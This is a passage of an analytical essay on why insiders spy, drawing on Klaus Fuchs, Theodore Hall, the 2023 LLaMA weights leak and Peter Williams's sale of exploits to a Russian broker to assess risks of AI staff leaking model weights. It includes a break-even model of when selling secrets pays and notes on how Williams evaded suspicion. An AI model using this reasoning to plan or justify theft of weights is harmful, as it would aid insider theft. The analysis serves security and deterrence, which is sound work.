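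The writer Rebecca West, whom the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy quotes at length, replied that this was plain lying and cheating under a grander name. Her objection is fair, and the phrase explains only how Fuchs lived with the deception. He began it for simpler reasons. He said that he had complete confidence in Soviet policy at the time and did not hesitate to give all the information he had. After his arrest he also told Peierls that atomic knowledge should not be the private property of any one country. That argument mattered more to Theodore Hall, another physicist who spied at Los Alamos, than it did to Fuchs.

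Fuchs's confidence did not last. According to the longer extract from his confession in Spartacus Educational's *William Skardon*, he had already had doubts in 1939, when Stalin made his pact with Hitler, but overcame them. After the war he came to disapprove of many Soviet actions. At Harwell he began to "sift" what he passed on, though he could not say exactly when, because it "went up and down with my inner struggles". He last passed information in February or March 1949. He then missed one meeting through illness and, by his account, decided not to go to the next. The historian Richard Rhodes, however, writes that the Soviets broke off contact.

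Other facts suggest that his doubts were real but narrower than they might sound. While he was, by his own account, holding material back, Fuchs gave Feklisov an outline of hydrogen-bomb theory and results from American bomb tests in the Pacific. After his release in 1959 he moved to East Germany, where he later joined the central committee of the ruling party. Time's *Return of the Traitor* mentions a report that he had begun to doubt communism in prison, but his later career makes this hard to believe. The evidence better fits Skardon's testimony that Fuchs still believed in communism but objected to the way Russia practised it.

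### The £100

Fuchs told Skardon that he had accepted expenses early in his spying, and £100 after he returned to Britain in 1946. The £100 was less than a tenth of his yearly salary at Harwell. It is unclear why he took it, but it was too little to explain years of spying, most of which he had already done.

Fuchs's own explanation for taking the £100 involves Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who had been caught passing atomic secrets to the Soviets in Canada. May had taken money, and a friend who knew him told Fuchs that it was only a token. After thinking about this, Fuchs accepted the £100 as what Skardon called "a symbolic payment signifying his subservience to the cause".

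The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy focused on why Soviet officers offered the money, describing small payments as their standard technique for corrupting agents further, marking their submission and making it possible to blackmail them later. Fuchs could still have been right about his own reasons for accepting. He was beginning to have doubts at about the time of the payment, and Kurt Singer, a writer on espionage whom the committee quotes, thought he took the money to show that there was no road back. Singer offers no evidence for this and puts the sum at a few hundred pounds. But his idea would explain why a man who had spied for about five years for little more than expenses accepted a reward when his faith was weakening.

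In each of these explanations, what the money meant or how it could later be used matters far more than what it could buy. The Soviets could have used it to pressure Fuchs, but there is no sign that they did, even when the meetings stopped.

### Conviction and company

Ideology explains Fuchs's offer better than any other motive in MICE. He had been a communist for about nine years before he had a secret to give away, and had risked prison in Germany for his beliefs. Singer thought that internment had renewed his faith in communism by making him feel persecuted, and Fuchs did complain to Skardon that the camp in Canada had kept newspapers from him. Resentment may have contributed, but he was a committed communist long before the camp, and the German invasion of the Soviet Union was closer in time to his offer.

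The case for ego is weaker. The Joint Committee imagined Fuchs and May, both shy bachelors, enjoying the secret knowledge that they were affecting the destiny of nations. This is a guess based on their temperament, and the committee itself described Pontecorvo as sociable and fond of telling jokes. West's charge of vanity is more convincing. She noticed that it never seemed to occur to Fuchs that such decisions might not be his to make. Skardon's testimony supports her, since Fuchs had claimed the right to follow his conscience and to put loyalty to "humanity generally" above his oath. This shows great confidence in his own judgement rather than a need for praise.

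RASCLS adds less to the explanation of why Fuchs started spying. Jürgen Kuczynski was a senior comrade, so authority and social proof may have played a part, but Fuchs had already decided to spy when he went to Kuczynski, who helped mainly by knowing whom to contact.

Personal liking should matter more once an agent has a handler. Ursula Kuczynski wrote that she and Fuchs spent up to half an hour together when two minutes would have done, and that nobody outside such isolation could guess "how precious these meetings with another German comrade were". But she was describing her own loneliness, and she added that a short walk looked less suspicious than parting at once. Distillations' *Harry Gold* (2019) describes Gold and Fuchs sitting in a car above Santa Fe in September 1945, talking like old friends. Yet in 1950 Fuchs could not tell the FBI Gold's name and failed to recognise him in photographs,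 though he identified him from film. Fuchs may have been protecting Gold at first.

The changes of handler are better evidence. Between 1941 and 1949 Fuchs worked with a GRU officer at the embassy, then Ursula Kuczynski, then Gold, who was in another country and worked for another Soviet service, and finally Feklisov. An agent loyal mainly to one person would probably have faltered at one of these changes, but Fuchs carried on through all of them, even after a gap of several months when he returned to Britain. Gold's report on an early meeting, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Harry Gold*, describes a man who had clearly worked with the Soviets before and knew exactly what he was doing. Friendly company may have made the work easier to bear, but it does not seem to be why he continued.

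Commitment and consistency has more support. Fuchs first reported that a bomb project existed, then shared his own calculations, and later gave away the bomb's design, much as Burkett's theory would predict. But his access grew at the same time. He had no bomb design to give in 1941, so his record would look similar even if he had wanted to tell the Soviets everything from the start.

The two clearest examples of social proof in Fuchs's case did not involve a recruiter. He took the £100 after hearing how May had regarded his own payment, and he linked his later doubts to the people around him. Before the war most of his English friends had been on the left, but at Harwell he met people of all kinds and came to admire what he called their "deep rooted firmness". He worried more about these friendships than about the law. When he confessed, he told Skardon that his conscience was clear but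 that he was troubled about the effect on his friends.

Persuasion explains Gold much better. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, described Gold's path in an article republished as *Crime of the Century* (2022). Marxist theory bored Gold, and he never joined the party. A communist friend upset him with accounts of honest people starving in Russia, and when Gold wondered how to help, the friend had an answer ready. Hoover was writing about his own bureau's success and had reason to make Soviet methods look sinister. Even so, Fuchs had sought out the Soviets himself before he met Gold in Santa Fe, whereas Gold had come to spying through a patient friend.

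### The comparison with AI staff

Fuchs belonged to a small scientific elite, as leading AI researchers do. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that about 200,000 people worked on the wartime project but only a few hundred could have given the Soviets information of sweeping importance, because a useful spy had to understand the secrets as well as have access to them. A spy would still need that understanding to pass on the methods used to train AI models. It matters less for model weights, which someone could copy without understanding them, so a systems administrator might be as dangerous as a famous researcher.

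Fuchs also worked amid intense rivalry between states, and he cared far more about a cause than about his employer. Both could be true of someone at an AI company. His origins are a poor basis for comparison. Peierls, a refugee from the same country, stayed loyal, while May, who also spied, was born in Britain, and David Greenglass, an army machinist who spied at Los Alamos, was born in New York.

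The resemblance is weaker in the beliefs themselves. Communism in the 1930s was a mass movement, and its parties in many countries told their members that the Soviet Union was building the future. A believer with a secret knew which government should have it, and usually knew somebody who could deliver it. Concern about AI risk and support for open science are not tied to any state in this way, and neither has an equivalent of Kuczynski. A researcher who held either belief and still wanted to help a foreign government would have to approach it without a trusted friend to make the introduction.

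Fuchs's beliefs were about politics, not atomic energy. He doubted that knowing what the work in Birmingham was before he accepted it would have made any difference. Many AI researchers have convictions about AI itself, so they would care how a leak affected its development. The closest equivalent to Fuchs today would be a researcher who believed in a particular foreign state and happened to work on AI.

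The war also made Fuchs's choice easier to justify. The Soviet Union was fighting Germany, and his barrister asked the court to consider that Fuchs had wanted to help it win. An American researcher who passed secrets to China today could not claim to be helping an ally. But Fuchs kept spying for more than three years after Germany surrendered, so the alliance can explain only part of what he did.

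Finally, Fuchs had no fortune to lose. When he came under suspicion, he thought he could leave Harwell for a university post without losing much. A researcher with millions in unvested shares would give up far more, which might deter someone with moderate convictions. It would probably not have deterred Fuchs, who told Skardon he had known since his days in the German underground that he was carrying his life in his hands. Wealth also makes lawful protest easier, because a rich researcher who loses faith in a company can afford to resign and explain why in public.

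## Theodore Hall, the LLaMA leak and the belief that knowledge should be shared

Theodore Hall (1925–1999) was the youngest physicist at Los Alamos and, like Fuchs, told the Soviet Union how the plutonium bomb worked. He later said he had thought it dangerous for only one country to have the bomb, a reason that did not depend on communism. Many people who work on AI fear a similar concentration of power, and others believe that science should be open or that a race between states could end in disaster. A recruiter could appeal to any of these beliefs. But several scientists who shared Hall's worry in the 1940s kept the secrets they knew, so the belief alone cannot explain what he did.

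### Two friends look for a Soviet agent

Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and in January 1944 reached Los Alamos, where he worked on implosion, the method for setting off the plutonium bomb. By summer the German army was retreating. According to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*, an account sympathetic to Hall, he began to fear that the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union. In October he travelled to New York, supposedly to spend his 19th birthday with his family. He and Saville Sax, his former Harvard roommate, used the trip to look for someone who could pass information to Moscow.

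Hall and Sax had no one to introduce them to Soviet intelligence. Hall tried Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in Manhattan, where an employee gave him the name of Sergei Kurnakov, a journalist who also worked for Soviet intelligence. Sax asked at a distributor of Soviet films and got the same name.

Soviet officers in New York described what happened next in a cable to Moscow on 12 November 1944, which American codebreakers later read and the CIA included in *Selected Venona Messages*. Kurnakov reported that Hall had "an exceptionally keen mind and a broad outlook" and was "politically developed". Hall gave him a report on Los Alamos and named the main people working there. The next day, hoping to meet someone more senior sooner, Hall sent Sax to the Soviet consulate with a copy. Hall had to leave for New Mexico two days later, so the vice-consul who received Sax had little time to decide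 whether to trust the two strangers. He and a colleague told Kurnakov to sound Hall out, reassure him and arrange a way to stay in touch. In Burkett's account of recruitment, the officer makes the other person feel that a chance is about to disappear, but here the officers were under that pressure because Hall was about to leave.

The officers also wrote that Hall had acted on Sax's advice. They described Sax by a code word that probably meant he belonged to the Young Communist League, and his mother as a Communist Party member who worked for a Russian relief organisation. This makes Sax look more like a recruiter than a courier, but the officers had known the two friends for a few weeks at most. In The Nation's version, which relies on later recollections, the friends had worried since Harvard that America was excluding its Soviet ally from some new weapon, and they talked over what to do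 and decided together. In both versions the friends approached the Soviets first, and neither version mentions payment.

Later that year Sax went to New Mexico, where Hall handed him a sheet of paper describing implosion. The Associated Press' *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years* attributes this to *Bombshell*, a 1997 book by the journalists Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who think Hall was the first to tell the Soviets about implosion. They report he passed on more details twice in 1945. Hall and Fuchs did not know about each other, so the Soviets could check one man's reports against the other's, which must have been valuable to officials who suspected a trick. Albright and Kunstel estimate that together the two men brought the Soviet bomb forward by two to five years, more than historians usually attribute to Fuchs. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks it is difficult to put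 any figure on the time the spies saved, as he told a reader of his essay *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015).

### Hall's account of his reasons

When the FBI questioned Hall in March 1951, he said he had never given information to anyone not entitled to it. Prosecutors never charged him. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, they had too little evidence apart from the decoded cables, which the government would not reveal in open court. The Nation disputes this explanation and suggests that the Air Force protected the family because Hall's brother Edward was designing its missiles. The cables became public in 1995. When journalists came to Hall's door, he had a solicitor tell them he did not want to be interviewed, according to The Independent.

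He finally explained himself in written statements for *Bombshell*. He wrote that in 1944 he had been "worried about the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war. He feared that a depression might turn America fascist. He admitted no specific act of espionage and said that he had expected only a brief meeting, to let the Soviets know that the project existed. Fuchs had described his own first intentions in almost the same way. A year later Hall told CNN more directly that he had decided to give atomic secrets to the Russians to break the monopoly. In a clip that NPR played in KSMU's *Steve James on his new film about a Manhattan Project scientist* (2023), Hall answers "No" when someone asks whether he had thought that he was breaking the law and might be executed.

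This explanation came more than fifty years after the event, and Wellerstein is suspicious of it. He thinks the balance of power was an easier reason to give in 1997 than in 1944, and places Hall's real motives somewhere between ideology and ego. When he shows his students Hall's Los Alamos badge photo, he tells them they have already met this kind of person, the gifted 19-year-old who thinks he knows better than everyone else. Wellerstein is guessing from Hall's age, though he adds that Hall seemed to recognise how brash he had been.

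The cable of November 1944 is better evidence, because nobody wrote it to defend Hall. It describes a young man with left-wing politics and a close friend from a communist family, and the part that codebreakers recovered does not mention monopoly. Hall may still have worried about an American monopoly at the time, as other scientists on the project certainly did. That worry would have given him a reason to share the secret, but his politics explain why he shared it with the Soviet Union. Someone with no sympathy for the Soviet Union might have been just as frightened of a bomb in Stalin's hands. Hall admitted in the 1990s that he had been mistaken about the nature of the Soviet state, and that mistake seems essential to his decision.

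### Scientists who held the same view and kept the secret

Burkett's case for his six principles of persuasion is weakened by a lack of examples in which an approach failed. One of the best-known failures took place in Robert Oppenheimer's kitchen in Berkeley in early 1943, shortly before he became director of Los Alamos. Haakon Chevalier, a close friend who lectured in French literature, told him that George Eltenton, a British chemical engineer they both knew, had a way of getting technical information to Soviet scientists. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that he had called this a terrible thing to do and that the conversation ended there. Chevalier always said he had been warning his friend about Eltenton, not recruiting for him, but he agreed that Oppenheimer wanted nothing to do with it.

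Oppenheimer's sympathies were close to Hall's. His wife and brother had belonged to the Communist Party, he had given money to its causes, and historians still argue about whether he had once been a member. The appeal made to him would also have been familiar to Hall. As Oppenheimer described it to an army security officer that August, the Soviets were fighting for their lives while unfriendly American officials held back information an ally ought to have, and Eltenton's channel would make up for this. He added that he could see a case for the president telling the Russians about the work, but did not like the idea of having it "moved out the back door".

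In RASCLS terms, the approach had several strengths. It came from someone Oppenheimer liked, within a circle that shared his politics, and it appealed to his sense of what allies owe each other. But Chevalier asked once and dropped the subject, so the failure proves little about what a patient intelligence officer might have achieved. The case also suggests that people who refuse to spy may still protect the friend who asked them. Oppenheimer waited months to report the conversation, at first refused to name Chevalier, and invented details that he later called a cock-and-bull story. Those lies contributed to the loss of his security clearance in 1954.

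The physicist Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark and was advising the project, wanted to tell the Soviets about the bomb, as Hall did, but he sought permission from the leaders who could grant it. Bohr thought that the Soviets would find out anyway, and that if they learned of the bomb only after America had used it, they would never trust an offer of joint control. He therefore proposed telling them that the project existed, without technical details, before the bomb was finished and while the wartime alliance held. He put this to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. Churchill was hostile from the start and Roosevelt seemed encouraging, but in September they agreed to reject the idea and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Hall began looking for a Soviet agent about a month later, presumably unaware of any of this.

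The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza had meanwhile written to Bohr, inviting him to settle in Moscow and continue his work there. Bohr showed the letter to British intelligence and cleared his polite refusal with them before he sent it. He made his case to the public only in 1950, in an open letter to the United Nations.

Unlike Bohr, the 19-year-old Hall could not get a meeting with the president. That probably mattered, but he does not seem to have tried any lawful route before he went to Amtorg. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with much less influence than Bohr, simply left the project. The Nation writes that he quit because the Soviets had been shut out. In an account published in 1985, Rotblat himself said he had joined to stop Hitler from having the only bomb, and saw no reason to stay once he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one.

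### The LLaMA leak

LLaMA is a family of large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. When Meta announced it in February 2023, it let outside researchers download the weights. Other companies usually only let outsiders send questions to models running on the companies' own computers. Applicants filled in a form and Meta approved them case by case, according to CyberScoop. In June 2023, two U.S. senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks. They quoted its explanation that access would help researchers make such models more robust and reduce their known problems (U.S. Senate, 2023).

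About a week after the announcement, a user called "llamanon" posted the smallest and largest versions, with 7 billion and 65 billion weights, on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023). The post linked to a torrent, in which each person who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so there was no central copy for Meta to delete. Somebody also jokingly asked Meta, through a request on GitHub, where it published LLaMA's code, to add the torrent link to its official page. Meta replied that it still aimed to share its models with researchers. In July it released a successor, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download.

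The leaker's identity and motive are unknown. The leaker may have believed in open science and wanted everyone to have free access, or may have wanted the admiration of a forum full of people trying to run a chatbot at home, found the application form annoying, or enjoyed causing trouble. The joke on GitHub doesn't settle the motive, because another person may have made it. Llamanon may have been an approved researcher, or may have got the files from one who had no intention of sharing them. Because so many people could apply for access, the leaker did not have to be a Meta employee.

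Another reason the leak is a poor example of espionage is that Llamanon gave the weights to everyone at once, including foreign intelligence services, so no service had to recruit anyone to get them. Hall, by contrast, chose a single recipient and relied on it to keep quiet.

### From a belief to a secret disclosure

An officer who wanted to use a researcher's convictions would probably begin by agreeing with them. The three beliefs below all have respectable public defenders, so a researcher who heard a new acquaintance repeat them at a conference would have no reason to be alarmed.

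The practical case for open science is strong. Outsiders who have a model's weights can examine its inner workings, find faults that its makers missed, and repeat an experiment years later. Those who depend on a company's servers can do little of this, and they lose access when the company withdraws the model. Yann LeCun argued for openness throughout his time as Meta's chief AI scientist, and in 2023 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, organised a public statement in its favour. A recruiter could add that secrecy is pointless because scientists elsewhere will soon make the same discoveries. Wellerstein traces this argument to physicists of the late 1940s, who said that the one real secret had been that a bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. He explains that generals such as Leslie Groves would have replied that a rival needs years to work out the industrial know-how,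 and that secrecy was meant to delay rivals.

With AI, the physicists' argument applies better to training methods than to weights. Several labs have arrived at similar methods independently, but nobody can rediscover a particular model's weights, because they are a company's creation rather than a fact of nature. The belief that knowledge should be shared also doesn't justify sharing it in secret. A researcher who quietly passes weights to one government has not made science more open, because the public still cannot see them and a second institution now has an interest in keeping them secret. Someone who broke the law for the sake of openness would more naturally publish the weights, as llamanon did.

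The objection to monopoly is closest to Hall's. In its strongest form, the objection is that whoever alone controls a decisive technology can dictate to everyone else, and even a decent government or company may have a worse successor. Hall's fear of what a depression might do to American politics was an argument of this kind. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that releasing models openly would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. China's premier, Li Qiang, warned at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Li was arguing for international cooperation, and people who agree with him are no more likely to spy. But an intelligence officer from any state that considered itself behind could use the same argument on a researcher without making anything up.

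Someone who opposes a monopoly on a technology still has to explain why the remedy is to give it to one particular state. Two holders of a dangerous technology may be safer than one, or may only mean that two governments can threaten people with it. The person who passes the secret cannot set conditions on its use or take it back. The premise that there is a monopoly is also weaker in AI than it was in 1944. Hall had reason to believe that America would be the only country with the bomb for years. Several companies in the United States and China now build advanced models, so a theft from one of them would mostly change which of them is ahead.

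Fear of a race can lead people to opposite conclusions, which makes it a harder belief to exploit. Some want everyone to slow down. In March 2023, the same month as the LLaMA leak, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking labs to pause their largest training projects for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, signed it. Others want rivals to be evenly matched, so that none can expect to win outright and all have a reason to negotiate. In the strongest version of this view, the most dangerous moment is when one side is about to gain a permanent advantage, because the other may attack to prevent it.

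Passing secrets to the side that is behind makes little sense for researchers who want a slowdown, because it speeds that side up and gives the leader less room for caution. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team could gain speed by skimping on safety. They found that the danger could grow as the teams learned more about each other's capabilities. The model is simple, but it shows that parity need not make a race safer. No single researcher who wants a balance can see enough of both sides to know whether a disclosure would create one or upset it.

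Hall's prediction was half right at best. He expected two opposing nuclear powers to agree to ban the weapon, but they built tens of thousands of them. The Nation argues in his defence that American officers were planning a massive first strike on the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, and that the early Soviet bomb may have prevented one. Military staffs plan for many wars that their governments never intend to start, so the plans do not show whether the United States would have attacked. Even if Hall's disclosure did prevent a war, he could not have known in 1944 that it would.

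### Whether lawful outlets weaken the appeal

Hall, in a guarded wartime laboratory, had far fewer ways to act on his views than an AI researcher has now. A researcher with strong views about AI can publish, move to a lab that releases its weights, resign and criticise the company, or report a danger to the authorities. If these routes work, a recruiter who offers a chance to "do something" has little to add. The cases of Oppenheimer, Bohr and Rotblat give this idea some support, since each found a way to hold his view without spying. But nobody can count the people who would have spied if they had no outlet, and these three might have refused anyway.

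Lawful outlets also satisfy some beliefs better than others. A researcher who wants more open science can spend a career at a lab that releases weights. The old employer's secrets would stay secret, but few people would risk prison to reveal them once they could do similar work in the open. Publishing helps less than it might seem to, because companies decide which results their employees can publish. No lawful outlet would have been enough for someone like Fuchs, who wanted a particular state to have what he knew.

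Resigning is the simplest protest, and wealth makes it easier, but companies can also use employees' shares to silence those who leave. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or risk losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the arrangement became public, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares and released former employees from the agreements.

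Kokotajlo was among the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, who published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that June. They pointed out that whistleblower laws generally cover reports of illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism, to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. This last request comes closest to a leak, but their position was much nearer to Bohr's than to Hall's, because they accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets and that anyone raising a concern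 should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily.

American law still only partly protects AI whistleblowers. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, some state laws forbid retaliation, and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders or breaches of securities rules. The Act would not obviously cover a report that a model was dangerous. California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by protecting certain safety staff at large developers when they report a catastrophic risk.

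In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, who would need only to act in good faith, not to prove that anyone had broken the law. They could report any security lapse that might let a person, "including a foreign entity", acquire AI technology by theft. An engineer who reported that the weights were easy to copy would therefore have legal protection. The bill was still pending in July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warned in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it might leave out evaluators hired to test advanced models and employees who report breaches of state AI law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026)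 did not list it among enacted laws that August.

An official channel for raising concerns that exists on paper but achieves nothing could even help a recruiter. Bohr used the proper channels, and according to The Nation the FBI watched him for it. Rotblat later recalled that security officers had suspected him of planning to defect to the Soviets, and that he had to promise not to tell colleagues why he was leaving. If Hall had known how the authorities treated these men, he could reasonably have concluded that the proper channels were useless. An AI researcher whose company has ignored their warnings for a year may be flattered when a stranger takes those warnings seriously. The people with the fewest lawful options are often outside the wealthy core of the labs, such as a contracted evaluator whom the federal bill might not cover, or an engineer whose visa depends on the job.

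## Peter Williams: a well-paid manager who sold secrets

Unlike Fuchs and Hall, Peter Williams sold secrets mainly for money. He was an Australian manager at an American maker of hacking tools. Between 2022 and 2025, he stole eight of its products and sold them to a Russian company under contracts worth up to $4 million. He was earning several hundred thousand dollars a year at the time, so financial need alone is a poor explanation.

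### His job and his pay

Williams worked for Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant looks for flaws in widely used software and writes exploits, programs that use those flaws to break into phones and computers. The most valuable are zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know. Trenchant sells its tools only to the US government and selected allies. Before he joined one of the firms that became Trenchant, Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, in a section that checked security products for government use. He moved to Washington on a work visa in July 2023 and became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024.

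Prosecutors said Williams earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025, including more than $775,000 in 2024, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which draws on both sides' sentencing papers. His 2024 pay was higher than the top base salary for research scientists at OpenAI, although many AI staff earn far more than that in shares.

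### Eight sales in three years

In April 2022 Williams opened an email account under the name John Taylor and wrote to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys and resells exploits. The first contract was for about $240,000. Each contract promised a payment once the buyer confirmed that the code worked, and more if it kept working. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports from a court document that in one case Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. In September 2023 Operation Zero announced that it would pay up to $20 million for some phone exploits. Williams signed a $2 million contract that December, which matched the advertised rates.

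Williams received much less than the contracts promised. One U.S. Department of Justice announcement says he received $1.3 million, but Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* points out that the court documents give this sum only for the first payments, so he may have received more. Another Justice Department announcement, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, says he admitted in his plea agreement to the thefts, the sales and a $35 million loss to his employer.

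Prosecutors said he spent about $1.3 million on luxuries during these years, more than half of it on holidays. He also bought a Tesla, a Porsche, jewellery and $5,000 worth of luggage, and he put down $300,000 on a $1.5 million house in Washington. The charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), lists 22 watches, seven of them replicas, among the property he stood to lose.

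In October 2024, the month Williams was promoted, the FBI told Trenchant that some of its code had reached a foreign broker. Trenchant opened an inquiry and had Williams oversee it. The company later fired one of his subordinates, a developer who denied taking anything, and prosecutors said Williams stood by while this man took the blame. In June 2025 Williams sold an eighth tool for $500,000 and delivered it days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts. There he described the easiest way for an insider to have taken the code, which was the method he had used. He confessed on 6 August, when the agents showed him his contracts and records of the payments.

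Williams pleaded guilty that October to two counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison; prosecutors had asked for nine years. A later judgment brought the compensation he owes to $11.3 million, according to Zero Day. Prosecutors had wanted $35 million, based on Williams's estimate of what two of the tools were worth.

### The buyer

There is no public evidence that an intelligence service ever approached Williams. He contacted the broker himself, and it is unclear whether anyone at Operation Zero knew that John Taylor was Williams. In espionage terms he was a volunteer, although he approached a business rather than an intelligence service.

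American law distinguishes trade-secret theft from economic espionage, in which the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its instrument. Prosecutors charged Williams only with trade-secret theft. In the charging document, they alleged that he meant the secrets to go to a buyer based in Russia, but they did not mention the Russian state. His lawyer told the court that prosecutors would have brought more serious charges if they had believed he knew the tools would reach Putin's government.

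That argument shows what prosecutors did not set out to prove, but it doesn't show that Williams was unaware of where his tools might go. Operation Zero openly advertised the Russian government as a customer. Prosecutors told the court that Williams knew the broker could resell his tools, according to Information Age's *Aussie cyber exec faces jail for selling secrets to Russia*. He had direct evidence of this when he found a South Korean broker using code he had sold to the Russians, and he then sold at least one more tool. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero on the day Williams was sentenced. It said that the firm had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", as MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports. It did not identify this user, so whether the tools reached a Russian agency remains unproven.

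A broker like this makes much of the usual recruitment cycle unnecessary. Operation Zero published its prices and waited for sellers, so nobody had to spot Williams, study his character or befriend him. Prosecutors said he chose Operation Zero because it paid the most. The deals resembled his ordinary work, with written contracts and technical support after delivery, which may have made it easier for him to think of them as business.

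### What each side said about his motive

Prosecutors said Williams acted out of simple greed. They described his growing "desire for more money, a better lifestyle, bigger home and more jewels" and said any money troubles came from his own extravagance.

Williams wrote to the judge that he had been suffering from anxiety, burnout and depression, and had financial difficulties. He accepted that his mental state had not caused the crimes, but said it explained his poor judgement. His brother wrote that Williams had spoken of significant financial pressure as the family's only earner. His wife described years of overwork but did not mention a shortage of money. His lawyer said the spending was an attempt to make up for his long absences from his wife and children.

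Both accounts may be partly true. A family that spends about $200,000 a year on holidays can feel short of money even on a very large salary, so Williams may have felt real pressure that he had created himself. That pressure could help explain the first sale only if it came before it. He bought the house three years after that sale, so the house cannot explain it, and neither side is reported to have put a figure on any debts he had in April 2022. The letter writers all hoped for a shorter sentence, while the prosecutors wanted a longer one.

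His lawyer also said Williams had sold only the tools he thought "least likely to create harm". That claim is hard to reconcile with his own estimate that two of them were worth $35 million, although an expensive tool is not always the most dangerous one. The claim sounds more like a later justification than a motive. There is no sign of coercion or of sympathy for Russia, and he had spent most of his career helping governments that Russia treats as opponents. Of the four motives in MICE, money fits by far the best.

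### Payment against wealth at risk

A simple calculation shows what a fortune in shares might do to an offer of this size. Let M be the payment, E the value of the shares the seller would lose on discovery, and F the cost of prison expressed in money. If p is the chance of being caught, the seller keeps M with probability 1 − p and loses E + F with probability p. The sale breaks even when (1 − p)M = p(E + F), which gives

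p = M / (M + E + F)

M appears in the denominator because a seller who is caught has to hand over the payment, as Williams did. On average, the sale makes money if p is below the break-even value and loses money if p is above it. Suppose somebody offers $1.3 million to an AI engineer who would lose $5 million in shares if caught, ignoring prison. The break-even chance of being caught is 1.3/6.3, or about 21 per cent. If the engineer thinks the chance is one in ten, the sale looks profitable, but at one in three it does not.

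Once the engineer has sold the shares, E falls to zero. F must still be above zero, because nobody values prison at nothing. If F were zero too, the break-even chance would be 100 per cent, and selling secrets would be worthwhile at any risk short of certainty. A low estimate of F is the salary lost while in prison. For Williams, 87 months at his 2024 rate comes to about $5.6 million before tax, without counting his freedom or the rest of his career. Courts can also order compensation, which can be collected from the proceeds of the shares. In his case, the compensation was $10 million on top of the amount he had received.

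| What the seller loses if caught, besides the $1.3 million | Break-even chance of being caught |
|---|---|
| $5 million in shares | 21% |
| Nothing (shares sold, prison ignored) | 100% |
| $5 million in shares, $5.6 million for prison | 11% |
| $5.6 million for prison (shares sold) | 19% |
| $5.6 million for prison, $10 million in compensation (shares sold) | 8% |

Selling the shares therefore weakens the deterrent considerably, but the threat of prison and compensation remains. The size of the payment matters just as much. Williams may have been thinking of the $4 million in his contracts, which would raise the last figure in the table from 8 to 20 per cent. For someone with $44 million in shares, roughly the average at Anthropic when it listed, an offer of $1.3 million breaks even at 3 per cent. A buyer could bring that back to 21 per cent by offering about $11.4 million, which is less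 than Operation Zero's top advertised price for a phone exploit and which a government that badly wanted a leading model's weights could afford.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula wrongly assumes that every dollar is worth the same to a person in debt. An engineer with a tax bill and shares they can't sell yet may care more about $200,000 in cash than about a much larger loss on paper. High earners can also take on mortgages and school fees that their salaries barely cover.

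It also leaves out envy of richer colleagues, which would not show up in any measure of what an engineer stands to lose. Zero Day reports no such envy in Williams, but he knew his employer could earn tens of millions from tools like the ones he handled, and he may have compared his salary with that.

The formula depends on the seller's own estimate of the chance of being caught, and Williams had unusual reasons to think that chance was low. He could view all activity on Trenchant's secure network, he had used a false name, and he was overseeing the company's search for the thief. When suspicion fell on somebody else, he may have concluded that he was safe. Insiders with the most access to secrets often know the most about how their employer protects those secrets, so they may be especially prone to underestimating the risk of being caught.

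The danger of repeated sales is easy to underestimate. If each of eight sales carried a 5 per cent chance of discovery, and the risks were independent, the chance of being caught at least once would be about 34 per cent. Yet each new sale may seem to add little risk to someone who has already made one. Williams faced prison for the first seven thefts whether or not he committed the eighth, so he risked less for the extra $500,000 than he had for the first $240,000. This may partly explain why he carried on during the FBI's investigation, although it was still reckless to sell to the same buyer while agents were looking for the leak.

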